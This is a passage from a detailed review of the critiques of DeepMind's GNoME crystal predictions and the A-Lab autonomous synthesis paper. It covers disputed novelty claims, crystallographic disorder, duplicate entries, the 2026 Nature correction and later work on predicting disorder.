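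The critics' list of errors marks a different set of three compounds as "already reported": MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and MgTi₄(PO₄)₆. Barth and colleagues had described MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ in 1993. The A-Lab's pattern for it has a small peak near 17°, which Barth and colleagues had also seen and attributed to partial ordering of empty magnesium sites. By the critics' description, the A-Lab may therefore have made a fourth target at least approximately as predicted, though this one was not new either.

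Leeman and colleagues note that the three targets they accept had been reported only between 2021 and 2023, and that GNoME's copy of the ICSD dated from 2021. This explanation confuses the two projects, because the A-Lab's targets did not come from GNoME. The Register made a similar mistake in *DeepMind's robot chef cooks up 'novel' materials with a side of controversy*, which described the A-Lab's compounds as GNoME's predictions. The papers that Leeman and colleagues cite for MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ appeared in 2021 and 2022, so a thorough literature search might have found them.

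CaFe₂P₂O₉ is different because the report of the same compound, as the mineral crocobelonite, came out only after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper. The A-Lab was not the first to report the compound, but it appears to have made a predicted crystal that its designers could not have found in the published literature. This is a success if the question is whether calculations can identify compounds that chemists can make. Leeman and colleagues apply a stricter rule to discoveries, which excludes anything already published when the A-Lab paper appeared. Under that rule, the A-Lab made no new materials.

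The A-Lab team answered with the narrower claim that the compounds were "new to the A-Lab". Leeman and colleagues replied that this made the word "novel" in the paper's title and abstract highly misleading. A compound missing from the recipe software's training data is a fair test of whether the software can devise a recipe, but chemists may already know the material. Most readers would understand a claim to have made 41 "novel compounds" to mean that the materials were new to chemists.

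Google DeepMind declined to comment on the critique, according to Best of AI's summary of a report in The Register. A lead author on the A-Lab paper disputed the findings and promised a peer-reviewed response. The team published its re-analysis of the samples in 2026.

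## April 2024: chemists check GNoME's list for novelty, credibility and usefulness

The re-analysis of the A-Lab's diffraction patterns barely addressed GNoME's much longer list. A month later, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, experimental materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined whether the list's entries were credible, novel and useful in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They considered an entry credible if a chemist could make the proposed composition with the proposed structure, novel if it was more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and useful if there was some evidence of a use. They welcomed DeepMind's approach but found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

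The chemists began with GNoME Explorer, a set of 2,047 entries on the Materials Project's website, and read the first 250, looking for obvious problems. Because this search was deliberately selective, they also drew ten entries at random from the main release, which then held 384,870 entries. For each of the ten, they looked for the closest known crystal. They also counted space groups and radioactive elements across the whole release.

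### A proposed alloy beside a known one

The Explorer entry TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ has the same general formula as known compounds, although it looks like a complicated new alloy of four elements. Terbium, holmium and thulium are rare-earth metals with very similar chemistry and only slightly different sizes. If Ln stands for any rare earth, the formula becomes Ln₁₂Co₄, which simplifies to Ln₃Co. Chemists have made Ln₃Co with most of the rare earths, including holmium.

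| | Proposed by GNoME | Known compound |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ | Ho₃Co |
| Formula with Ln for any rare earth | Ln₁₂Co₄ | Ln₃Co |
| Cell edges (Å), in matching order | 6.14, 9.23, 6.89 | 6.21, 9.29, 6.92 |
| Angle β | 90.1° | 90° |
| Space group | Pm | Pnma |

GNoME's version of the Ho₃Co structure has cell edges that agree with the original's to about 1%. It differs mainly in putting terbium, holmium and thulium on separate sites, which removes most of the original's symmetry.

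Heat makes that separation less likely. If the three metals mix at random in the ratio 1:2:9, the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy by about 47 meV/atom at 1,000 K. For the ordered crystal to be more stable at that temperature, its energy would have to be at least that far below the random one's. Cheetham and Seshadri did not calculate the difference, but they consider ordering among such similar metals highly improbable. A chemist who tried to make the compound would probably get a solid solution belonging to a long-known family.

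A single structure can produce many entries of this kind. There are 25,025 ways to pick three of fifteen rare earths and divide the 12 Ln positions in this cell among them. Most of these formulas would not lie on the hull, but each would count as a separate candidate in a search for compositions missing from the databases.

### Substitutions and unlikely order

The way GNoME's formulas are written can hide such relationships. Explorer listed one boride as Ac(ErB₈)₃, which groups erbium with boron although the two have no special connection in the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri rewrote it as AcEr₃(B₆)₄, which shows that it is a hexaboride, a well-known type of compound with six boron atoms for each metal atom. The standard example, LaB₆, has a cubic cell with an edge of about 4.1 Å. The proposed crystal's cell has the same edge in two directions but is 16.5 Å long in the third, because it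 is a stack of four such cells, one containing actinium and three containing erbium.

TbSmSeO₂ has a similar problem. The known compound La₂SeO₂ has the same framework, and terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 Å). GNoME's version puts them on separate sites, which removes the crystal's centre of symmetry, the point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side.

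Other entries show little novelty, though their order is not in doubt. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ closely resembles K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, a phosphate that chemists described in 1976. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, and the proposed cell is about 3% longer along each edge, which is consistent with arsenic atoms being larger than phosphorus atoms.

All ten randomly chosen entries corresponded to a structure in the ICSD, usually one with higher symmetry. Matching Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ to a known compound took some chemical knowledge. Hafnium and zirconium are almost interchangeable, and niobium would probably share their site in a metal-rich compound. Counting all three as zirconium gives Zr₁₆Ir₈N₄, the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N. Only Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ had the same space group as its known relative, an alloy of germanium, niobium and rhodium. Both are sigma phases, a common family of alloys. Cheetham and Seshadri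 were impressed that the calculations could identify new compositions in this family.

The chemists' demands for novelty and credibility are in tension. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is credible largely because a nearly identical compound exists, and they see little novelty in it for the same reason. Yet they open their own article by counting new compositions within known structure types as discoveries. By that definition, a chemist who made K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ for the first time would have discovered a compound, though not a surprising one. The objection is stronger for TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, which probably won't form as an ordered crystal and is a minor variation on Ho₃Co if disordered.

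### Too little symmetry

Cheetham and Seshadri found that the release as a whole has unusually low symmetry, as would be expected if artificial ordering were common. Its four most frequent space groups, Pm, P1, Amm2 and Cm, all lack a centre of symmetry and together account for 35% of the entries. P1, the second most frequent, has no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most frequent space groups lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. The ICSD's two most frequent groups, Pnma and P2₁/c, each account for about 8% of its structures, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's.

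These counts cover every entry, so they do not depend on how the chemists chose their examples. They are still indirect evidence, because the two collections also differ in chemistry, and different kinds of compound favour different space groups. Oxides are the compounds chemists have made most often, but *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports oxygen in only 44,611 of the 554,054 entries (8%) in a later release. This difference could explain part of the gap. But the individual examples show directly how ordering lowers the symmetry, and Cheetham and Seshadri are probably right that ordering is the main cause.

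### Trapped gas and scarce elements

Some compositions look wrong even apart from the question of order. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its metals can bind. With their usual charge of 3+, terbium and samarium would together balance six fluoride ions, leaving enough fluorine for 12 F₂ molecules. The proposed crystal contains many F₂ molecules, some isolated and some linking the metals, and Cheetham and Seshadri know of no fluoride with either feature. They suggest the cause may be that it is difficult to assign an energy to a gas in these calculations. If the reference energy for fluorine is slightly too high, a crystal that merely contains F₂ will appear more stable than it is.

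Palgrave, the University College London chemist who had challenged the A-Lab, pointed to a simpler case, H₂O₁₁, which has the atoms of one water molecule and five oxygen molecules. He told 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* (2024) that most high-school students could see that the formula did not look right. Cheetham told *Nature* for its feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* (2025) that he and Seshadri had found "quite a lot of things that were ridiculous". In their article, they had written more mildly that GNoME's overall compositions were credible and that this gave them confidence in the underlying approach.

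They also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute amounts. Ore containing a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived actinium isotope. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the release. They inflate the headline number, but chemists can easily filter them out, as the A-Lab team did when it chose its targets. The elements' scarcity also doesn't affect whether DFT is right about the compounds' stability.

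### Compounds and materials

Cheetham and Seshadri end by objecting to the word "material". In their field, they write, a compound becomes a material when it shows some function and could therefore be useful. By that definition, GNoME had produced "a list of proposed compounds" and no new materials. They also object to the claim of an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials, because GNoME did not consider polymers, glasses, composites and other classes of material.

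The lack of a demonstrated use counts against the claim by Merchant and Cubuk, in DeepMind's announcement, that the 380,000 stable materials "could power future technologies". It does not affect the central result of DeepMind's paper, which concerns calculated stability. Nobody can demonstrate a compound's function before making it, so requiring a demonstrated use would rule out any list of predictions, however accurate.

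DeepMind had offered some evidence of usefulness for a small part of the list, including 528 potential lithium-ion conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that many of the examples in DeepMind's paper contain large, easily distorted ions such as telluride or iodide, which let lithium move freely but tend to break down at a battery's voltage. Oxide and fluoride ions withstand the voltage but hold lithium more tightly. This objection is more informative than the one about the word "material" because it identifies a property, stability at a battery's voltage, that better screening would have to include.

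### DeepMind's reply and the case for the list

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by "all claims" in the paper. It said that GNoME had produced orders of magnitude more candidate materials than were previously known to science, and that scientists had independently synthesized hundreds of them. It also said that it had deliberately used known structures with different elements.

The last point is correct, since GNoME's main method was to substitute elements into known crystals. It answers the complaint that the list contains few new structure types, but not the complaint about disorder. DeepMind did not address disorder in the reply that 404 Media published. "Candidate materials" is a more careful phrase than the paper's "stable materials known to humanity". The hundreds of syntheses are the 736 matches with existing records. As for "orders of magnitude", the paper's count of stable crystals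 rose about ninefold, from 48,000 to 421,000, which is slightly less than one order of magnitude.

The list is most useful to someone who already knows which property to look for. Cheetham told 404 Media that he would not search two million compositions for a material to do a particular job, and that the method had to focus on specific needs. Schoop, Palgrave's co-author on the A-Lab critique, pointed out that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic compounds already on record. Calculations can screen a long list faster than a person can, but for many entries they would give the properties of an ordered crystal that is unlikely to form.

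Cheetham and Seshadri's own earlier work offers an argument for a longer list. They had found that most breakthroughs, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, so a stock ten times larger should help. But GNoME's entries are only calculations, without the recipes and measured data that come with known compounds.

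The case for using the list as training data is stronger, because nobody has to make the crystals. A network can learn how energy depends on the arrangement of atoms from data such as a correct DFT energy for an ordered TbSmSeO₂, even if that crystal never forms. GNoME's networks improved as the team added such energies. Keith Butler, a computational chemist at University College London who was not involved, told Axios that researchers who want to use these models for discovery need them to work "where we haven't looked before". As an example of this, the team cited its networks' success with crystals of five and six elements after training on crystals of at most four.

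Some of that extra complexity may be superficial, however. Another of the critics' examples, Dy₆Y₂Ho₁₁Lu(Cd₃Ru)₂, contains six elements, but four of them are rare earths. If all four are written as Ln, the formula simplifies to Ln₁₀Cd₃Ru, which has three components. Cheetham and Seshadri did not count how many five- and six-element entries would simplify in this way.

### From a few hundred entries to 380,000

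The first 250 Explorer entries can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because they were not a random sample and Cheetham and Seshadri name about ten examples without giving a tally of the 250. They could have estimated the share with any given fault to within about six percentage points if they had picked 250 entries at random and sorted each one.

All ten random entries had a relative in the ICSD, so most of the release probably does too. As a rough estimate, the share is at least 74% at the 95% confidence level, which means up to almost 100,000 entries could still have no such relative.

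Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that they had yet to find any strikingly novel compound, but expected that there must be some. Small samples are especially weak evidence that something rare is absent. Even if a random sample of 250 contained no strikingly novel compounds, the rate in the full release could still be 1.2%, or about 4,600 compounds. A collection in which one entry in a hundred is remarkable could be scientifically valuable, although chemists would need a way to find those entries.

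Aduru looked more broadly at how repetitive the list is. He grouped the 139,541 crystals that DeepMind had recalculated, which are not a random sample, by space group and by the ratio of atoms in the formula, ignoring which elements they were. This gave 8,429 groups, averaging about 17 crystals each, and 87.5% of the crystals were in groups of ten or more. The groups are an imperfect guide to structure types, because two unlike crystals can fall into one group and different orderings of one framework can fall into several. Still, the result fits the chemists' impression that the list contains many variations on a smaller number of patterns.

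### Duplicates in the released files

Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues have since compared GNoME's crystals automatically. This is difficult when crystals are described by their unit cells, as they usually are, because a tiny shift of one atom can break the symmetry and double the size of the cell. In *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, Widdowson and Kurlin (2025) instead list the distances from each atom to its 100 nearest neighbours. They compare these lists after adjusting for how densely the atoms are packed. If every atom moves by up to 0.01 Å, the measured difference between the original and altered crystals is at most 0.02 Å. A crystal's "local novelty distance" is its difference from the nearest crystal in a database.

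The method ignores which elements the atoms are, so its "duplicates" can be different compounds. Anosova's slides, *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (2026), give the example of GNoME's LiScPdPt, which matches HfInCu₂ in the ICSD to within 0.0001 Å. Both belong to the Heusler family of alloys, in which symmetry fixes every atom's place in a cubic cell and only the edge length can vary. Many such alloys have edge lengths within a narrow range, so some will match closely by chance. A chemist would say that LiScPdPt has a known type of structure but is a different compound from HfInCu₂.

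Anosova found 2,311 GNoME files whose text was identical to that of at least one other file, and 3,248 whose numbers all matched another file's. One group of nine contains different mixtures of yttrium, terbium, dysprosium and holmium, always with 20 rare-earth atoms to six of cadmium and two of ruthenium. This is the Ln₁₀Cd₃Ru pattern of Cheetham and Seshadri's six-element example. DFT should have moved the atoms at least slightly when the metals changed, so identical coordinates suggest a fault in the calculations or in the files. Two other entries place pairs of sodium atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible.

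Exact repeats make up less than 1% of the release. Chawla, in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (*Chemical & Engineering News*, 2025), reported that more than 10% of the stable crystals might be near-duplicates of existing ones, and that there were calls for *Nature* to retract the GNoME paper. The share of near-duplicates depends heavily on the tolerance used to match crystals. Anosova's slides show 3,457 GNoME crystals within 0.01 Å of one in the Materials Project, and 24,416 within 0.03 Å, or about 6% of the release. Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma* (2026), argues that no fixed tolerance can separate "same" from "different", because a long enough chain of tiny changes connects any two crystals. The 10% figure is therefore better evidence of how much GNoME relied on substitution than of how many entries are invalid.

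Starting from known crystals can also carry over errors in their reported structures. Zhang, Lee and colleagues, with Schoop among the senior authors, grew crystals of GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄ and found a structure type that no database contained (*New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, 2026). An earlier report had given LuNiSn₄ a more symmetrical structure, and the Materials Project lists several related compounds in that form. DFT could not correct the mistake because the calculation kept the starting symmetry. The newly found structure is 36 to 77 meV/atom lower in energy than the more symmetrical one. A search that substitutes elements into the database's version could repeat the error across the family. Zhang and colleagues tested two other AI models on this structure, but not GNoME, so their work illustrates a risk of the approach but does not measure how often it affected DeepMind's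 list.

### A longer list and a few more syntheses

The release that Cheetham and Seshadri examined included only crystals within 0.05 meV/atom of the hull. DeepMind's 2024 extension raised this limit to 1 meV/atom, and Aduru counted 554,054 entries in October 2026.

*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* gives a more optimistic estimate. Its machine-learning model classified 347,833 of the 554,054 structures, or 63%, as synthesizable based on their structure. This is one model's prediction about another model's output, and it does not show that chemists who tried to make these crystals would succeed with 63% of them.

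The same study searched the ICSD and found 17 GNoME structures that chemists had recently synthesized. That is few out of half a million, but new publications take time to appear in the ICSD. Like the 736 earlier matches, these are better evidence than a model's score, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

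## 2026: the A-Lab re-analysis and the correction in Nature

In January 2026, two years after the critique first appeared, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues amended the A-Lab paper. *Author Correction* reduced the number of compounds the laboratory was reported to have made from 41 to 36 and dropped the claim that they were new to science. It also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". An annotated copy published with the amended text shows the changes.

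The notice attributes the correction to readers' questions about whether diffraction could identify the structures unambiguously and whether the materials were new. Palgrave had sent both objections to the journal in 2023. *Nature* thanks its correspondents and the reviewers who assessed the team's new analysis of the diffraction data, but does not name any of them.

### From 41 of 58 to 36 of 57

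The team removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the paper because it had mistakenly included the compound in the training data. The notice does not specify which of the A-Lab's models had been trained on it, but the 2023 article had said that none of the 58 targets were in the recipe software's training data. The removal left 40 successes among 57 targets.

The team then re-analyzed the diffraction patterns of the 40 by hand and concluded that the A-Lab's software had been right about 36. The other four were inconclusive, meaning X-ray diffraction alone could not show whether the target was in the sample. The notice does not name these four, and the amended supplement's table of earlier literature lists them among the successes without marking them.

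| | Successes | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| Without the four inconclusive compounds | 36 | 57 | 63% |

These figures exclude Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which formed only after people reground or reheated the samples. The amended supplement still describes both as pure phases. Counting them would give 38 of 57, or 67%, compared with 74% in the original article.

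The re-analysis is better evidence than the original fits, because people did it and outside reviewers assessed it. The team also had its own measurements, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published plots. But the notice describes a check of only the reported successes, so it doesn't show how often the software missed a target that was present.

### A different 36 from the critics' 36

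The 2024 critique also discusses 36 successes, but they are a different set. Leeman and colleagues included the two compounds that people had reground or reheated, and excluded the seven partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample.

The correction's count of 36 excludes the two compounds made by hand but includes at least two of the seven partial successes, because the team removed only five compounds from the original 41. Subtracting the critics' 35 faulty cases from the 36 therefore does not give the number of compounds that survive both analyses.

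The notice describes the four inconclusive compounds as ones whose "presence" is uncertain. If the team tested only for presence, a partial success could stay in the count even if the compound made up less than 50% of the sample, the A-Lab's own threshold for ending a search.

### Earlier reports of the targets

In a table in the amended supplement, Szymanski and colleagues give the closest earlier report they found for each of the 57 targets, with notes on how the compound was studied. They found an earlier report for 36 of the 40 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making. Their notes and the published formulas allow a rough classification.

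| Earlier report | Compounds, out of 40 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elements share a site, or a site is only partly filled | 27 | K₄MgFe₃(PO₄)₅, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Composition reported, but no analysis of order | 4 | CaCo(PO₃)₄, MgCuP₂O₇ |
| Ordered, or no disorder mentioned | 5 | MnAgO₂, KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ |
| None found | 4 | CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaPrWO₆ |

Without the names of the four inconclusive compounds, the figures for the confirmed 36 can only be ranges. Chemists had already reported at least 32 of the 36, including 23 to 27 with shared or partly filled sites.

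The match was especially direct for K₄MgFe₃(PO₄)₅, because the target's exact formula appears in the title of a 2008 paper by Hidouri and colleagues. They described the compound using single-crystal X-ray diffraction and Mössbauer spectroscopy, a technique that probes the surroundings of iron atoms. They assumed that iron and magnesium were distributed at random, and their structure has higher symmetry than the ordered version in the Materials Project. They grew the crystal from a flux, a molten solvent. The A-Lab's collection of recipes covered solid-state synthesis, which may be why the team's search missed the paper.

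By contrast, the team found no earlier reports of four compounds: KBaPrWO₆, KBaGdWO₆, CaNi(PO₃)₄ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Even these have known relatives. In 1972, chemists reported Ba₂GdWO₆, which has barium in place of the potassium in KBaGdWO₆, and the team writes that CaNi(PO₃)₄ probably belongs to a larger family of mixed-metal phosphates.

Many of the earlier reports were in the ICSD, and the table gives entry numbers for 29 of the 40 compounds or close relatives of them. The A-Lab team had instead relied on the Materials Project's "theoretical" label, a handbook and its collection of published recipes. Searching the ICSD for each combination of elements would probably have revealed much of the problem before the first experiment.

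For some compounds, the table weakens the A-Lab's case for novelty more than the critics did. Leeman and colleagues had found no earlier report of a mixed Mn₂VPO₇, but the team lists a solid solution close to that composition from 2000. The team also lists reports of CaCo(PO₃)₄ from 1990 and CaMn(PO₃)₄ from 2009, which the critics had not cited. It dates the first report of MnAgO₂ to 2007, although the structure did not enter the ICSD until 2021.

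Some other matches are loose. The closest relatives of KMn₃O₆ in the table are a compound with 39% more potassium and one that contains water. KNa₂Ga₃(SiO₄)₃ has one potassium atom for every two sodium atoms, but the formula listed for the earlier material has more potassium than sodium. The compound reported earlier for NaMnFe(PO₄)₂ has the same composition as the target but the structure of the mineral alluaudite. The supplement gives the target an olivine-type structure. If the A-Lab made the olivine-type version, it would be a different polymorph from the one in the literature.

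An earlier report is also not always strong evidence that a compound exists. For CaCo(PO₃)₄, the 1990 report gave no diffraction patterns, assumed the structure of Co₂P₄O₁₂ and used the cell dimensions to argue for the composition. The pattern for CaMn(PO₃)₄ was of low quality and was not refined. These reports would not meet the standard of proof that Leeman and colleagues applied to the A-Lab. Other reports are much stronger, including nine based on single crystals.

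### Whether the claim of novelty was misread

Szymanski and colleagues write that their original claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation". They say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This agrees with one statement in the 2023 article, that all 58 targets were new to the A-Lab.

The article also claimed that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, as far as the team knew. In the amended supplement, only 13 of the 57 targets, counting failures as well as successes, have no earlier report. Some of the other 44 match an earlier report only loosely, and the team had warned that its search was "not exhaustive", but the original figure was still far too high.

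The new definition is reasonable for a test of recipe software. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ does not meet it because it was in the training data. But "new to the platform" depends on which papers the team collected, so a less complete collection would make more compounds count as new.

### Success with known and unknown compounds

The table also shows that the A-Lab's originally reported success rate was 31% for targets for which the team found no earlier report (four of 13) and 82% for the other 44. Fifteen targets remained unmade even after the team repeated some syntheses by hand, and nine of them were among those 13.

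| | Targets | Originally reported successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report listed | 44 | 36 | 82% |
| No earlier report found | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Removing the four inconclusive compounds would leave the first rate between 73% and 82%, and the second between 0% and 31%. The gap would remain, although 13 targets are too few to estimate the second rate precisely. The team may also have searched harder for reports of the compounds it claimed to have made.

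The gap has two plausible explanations. One is that some of the unreported compounds may be hard or impossible to make, whereas the reported ones are known to form. In support of this, six of the nine failures among unreported compounds stalled at a reaction with a driving force below 50 meV/atom. The other is that the software mistook known disordered phases for the ordered targets. Such mistakes can happen only where a similar known phase exists, so they too would raise the success rate among reported compounds.

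Both explanations could be partly right. Under either one, the A-Lab's overall success rate is a poor guide to how often it could make a compound that no one has made before.

### How 36 correct verdicts can include no new materials

The team's finding that the software was right about 36 compounds is, for most of the compounds, compatible with the critics' finding that the A-Lab discovered nothing new. This is mainly because the A-Lab team counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes, a practice that Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast with their own stricter rule.

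| | Szymanski and colleagues | Leeman and colleagues | Di Gianluca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the product is disordered | It can still count as the target | It is a different material from the prediction | The prediction has failed |
| If chemists had already reported the compound | It can still count as a success | It is not a discovery | It does not count as a success |

For four of the five lead-antimony pyrochlores, the team cites the same papers from 1985 and 1986 as the critics did. For the fifth, the indium compound, it cites a 1985 paper by members of the same group. The team also notes that the best fit in the paper on the tin compound, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, had tin and antimony sharing a site. Both sides can therefore agree that the A-Lab's sample contained a lead-tin-antimony pyrochlore. The software was right under the team's rule, although the A-Lab had remade a known compound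 under the critics' rule.

The same reconciliation applies to several other targets. The table lists disordered versions of Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, MgTi₂NiO₆, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ and Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, and the critics had matched all four to known disordered compounds. Mg₃NiO₄ is a similar case, though it is not among the 36. The team cites a 1992 study of magnesium nickel oxide solid solutions that includes this composition, but still describes its own product as a pure phase of the target.

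Under the team's rule, a verdict is correct if the software found roughly the right framework and composition, whether or not it could distinguish the predicted crystal from its disordered relative. That distinction depended on people even in 2023.

Some cases fall between these two positions. In 1991 Crennell and colleagues used neutron and X-ray diffraction to study a compound almost identical in composition to the target KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂, and concluded that its sodium and potassium were mostly or completely ordered. The compound they studied has the same space group as the one predicted for the target, written for a different choice of axes. If the A-Lab made the same compound, the prediction was right about the order, but the material had been known for more than 30 years.

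InSb₃(PO₄)₆ is still uncertain. Aatiq and colleagues, who reported it in 2008, noted that the likely space group was one with ordered indium and antimony, but they refined a structure in which the two share sites. The Materials Project predicts an ordered structure in that same space group. As with the indium pyrochlore, another laboratory X-ray pattern would be unlikely to distinguish the two models.

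### Where the two sides still disagree about the data

The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because the two sides also started from different views of what the diffraction patterns showed for some compounds. The critics rated the A-Lab's fits very poor for 18 of the 36 compounds. Those 18 could include Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, the two compounds made by hand and the four inconclusive ones, but at least 11 must still be in the team's count. A poor original fit does not prove that the target was absent, as the critics accepted for MnAgO₂, and the team's new fits may be much better.

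Ba₂ZrSnO₆ may be one of them, unless it is among the four inconclusive compounds. In the critics' fit, the disordered version of this target, BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, made up only 21% of the sample. The team's table lists the same solid solution from a 1996 paper. By the critics' fit, the sample would pass if the re-analysis required only that some version of the target be present, but not if it required the synthesis to reach 50%.

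The dispute over K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ is about whether the chromium entered the phosphate or formed a separate oxide. The A-Lab team cites a single-crystal structure from 2002 in which titanium and chromium share sites, so a compound with the target's composition exists. The critics fitted the A-Lab's diffraction pattern with a chromium-free phosphate and separate chromium oxide. X-rays barely distinguish the two metals, so measuring the chromium content of individual phosphate grains would be a more direct test than another refinement.

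KMn₃O₆ poses a similar problem. The critics tentatively suggested K₀.₃MnO₂, which is equivalent to K₀.₉Mn₃O₆ and has only 10% less potassium than the target. The compositions are so close that the dispute is about how the layers are stacked and where the potassium sits.

The two sides' accounts of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇ and Ba₆Na₂V₂Sb₂O₁₇ are harder to reconcile. The critics' proposed products contained no tantalum or antimony. The team cites a 2003 study in which Quarez and colleagues reported making both compounds and assigned them the same space group as the predictions. This makes the A-Lab's claims more plausible, but a shared space group does not establish how the atoms are arranged. Quarez and colleagues also found impurities in both samples and published no refinements for either, and the critics had cited later work that found a different structure for the tantalum compound.

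The question of whether the A-Lab made anything new now depends mainly on the four compounds for which the team found no earlier report. The critics did not accept any of the four, and the notice does not say whether any of them is among the inconclusive cases. They would also need different kinds of evidence:

| Compound | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| CaNi(PO₃)₄ | Evidence that calcium is in the phosphate, because the pattern is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄ |
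| KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆ | Evidence that potassium is in the crystal and occupies a separate site from barium |
| Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ | A fit that rules out other manganese phosphates |

Potassium and barium ions differ by 36 electrons, so a careful X-ray measurement could provide good evidence of whether they are ordered. Manganese is the only metal in Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, so that compound avoids the usual problem of two metals sharing sites. If all four compounds are real and ordered as predicted, they would make up 7% of the 57 targets. Including CaFe₂P₂O₉, which was also unreported when the team submitted its paper, would raise the figure to 9%.

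### Correction or retraction

Journals usually retract a paper when its main findings are no longer reliable, and correct it when they still stand. The argument for correcting this one is that much of it did not depend on the compounds being new. The A-Lab moved, heated and measured its samples largely without human help, and it chose recipes for compounds that were missing from its training data. After a manual check that outside reviewers assessed, the team still stood by 90% of the software's positive results. The annotated copy also lets readers compare the old claims with the new ones.

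The case for retraction would be that the paper's main claim was the discovery of new materials. Novelty was in the title and the abstract, and was why the result attracted so much attention. Without it, the paper describes an automated laboratory that mostly made known compounds or close relatives of them. The calls for retraction that *Chemical & Engineering News* reported in 2025 concerned the GNoME paper, not this one.

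A correction seems a reasonable remedy for a paper about laboratory automation, but it is less satisfactory for a paper about testing predictions. The 63% figure still combines ordered and disordered products, so it does not show how often the Materials Project predicted the right crystal.

Later accounts have treated the episode as a warning about checking results. In July 2026, Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported that the paper had been corrected after outsiders questioned the materials' novelty and the data, but it did not give the revised count. It said the A-Lab worked roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people still had to verify and interpret the results. The A-Lab ran its experiments in 17 days, and the correction appeared more than two years after the paper. Di Gianluca and colleagues, writing after the correction, still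 called the A-Lab's success rate disputed.

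## 2024 to November 2026: how often predicted compounds form when tested

The A-Lab's corrected count of 36 successes among 57 targets did not establish how often a database predicts the right crystal. Since 2024, researchers have investigated this question by estimating how many predicted crystals would turn out disordered, or by trying to make predicted compounds and searching the literature for earlier reports of the products.

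### Predicting disorder from a formula

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network to estimate, from a compound's formula alone, whether two or more of its elements share a site. They first counted disorder in the ICSD and found it in 47% of 219,719 structures. This figure includes positional disorder, in which a site is only partly filled or a group of atoms takes several orientations. They removed those cases and structures measured away from room temperature and normal pressure. Of the 118,684 structures left, 35% had elements sharing a site.

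Chemically similar elements, such as two rare earths, often share sites in these structures, while metals almost never share sites with non-metals such as oxygen. Similarity alone is not enough to predict disorder, so the network uses the whole formula. Each element is entered as a list of numbers that encodes its chemistry, weighted by its share of the atoms, and the network returns a probability of disorder. It classified 90% of the test structures correctly, compared with 75% for judging each formula only by its most easily mixed pair of elements and 65% for calling every structure ordered.

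The 90% figure may be slightly too high. About a third of the 118,684 entries repeat another entry's composition, and the paper describes randomly dividing individual entries rather than compositions between training and testing. The network may therefore have seen some of the test formulas in training. The GNoME team had avoided this problem by splitting its data by composition.

Jakob and colleagues then applied the network to two databases of predicted crystals. The lower figure in each range counts formulas with a disorder probability above 70%, and the higher figure counts those above 50%.

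| Collection | Share with elements sharing a site |
|---|---|
| ICSD, after the exclusions | 35% (recorded) |
| Materials Project, without its ICSD compounds | 39–47% (predicted) |
| GNoME, 554,054 entries | 80–84% (predicted) |

At the 70% threshold, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered compounds in its ICSD test set as disordered. If that rate held for GNoME, at least 79% of the entries would be disordered, so false alarms could not explain the result. But Jakob and colleagues warn that the network's error rate on GNoME's formulas is uncertain because they are very different from those in the ICSD.

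They offer two reasons why GNoME's share might be so high. Its crystals tend to contain more elements, which makes it more likely that two of those elements can share a site. The search also skipped compositions already in the Materials Project and the OQMD. Those databases leave out disordered compounds, so the search passed over known ordered compounds but could still rediscover disordered ones.

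The network's results mostly match the findings of the chemists who examined individual compounds. It flagged 16 of the 23 A-Lab products for which the critics had identified known disordered versions, and nine of the ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri had drawn at random. The exception contains actinium, and the ICSD has few compounds of such elements for the network to learn from.

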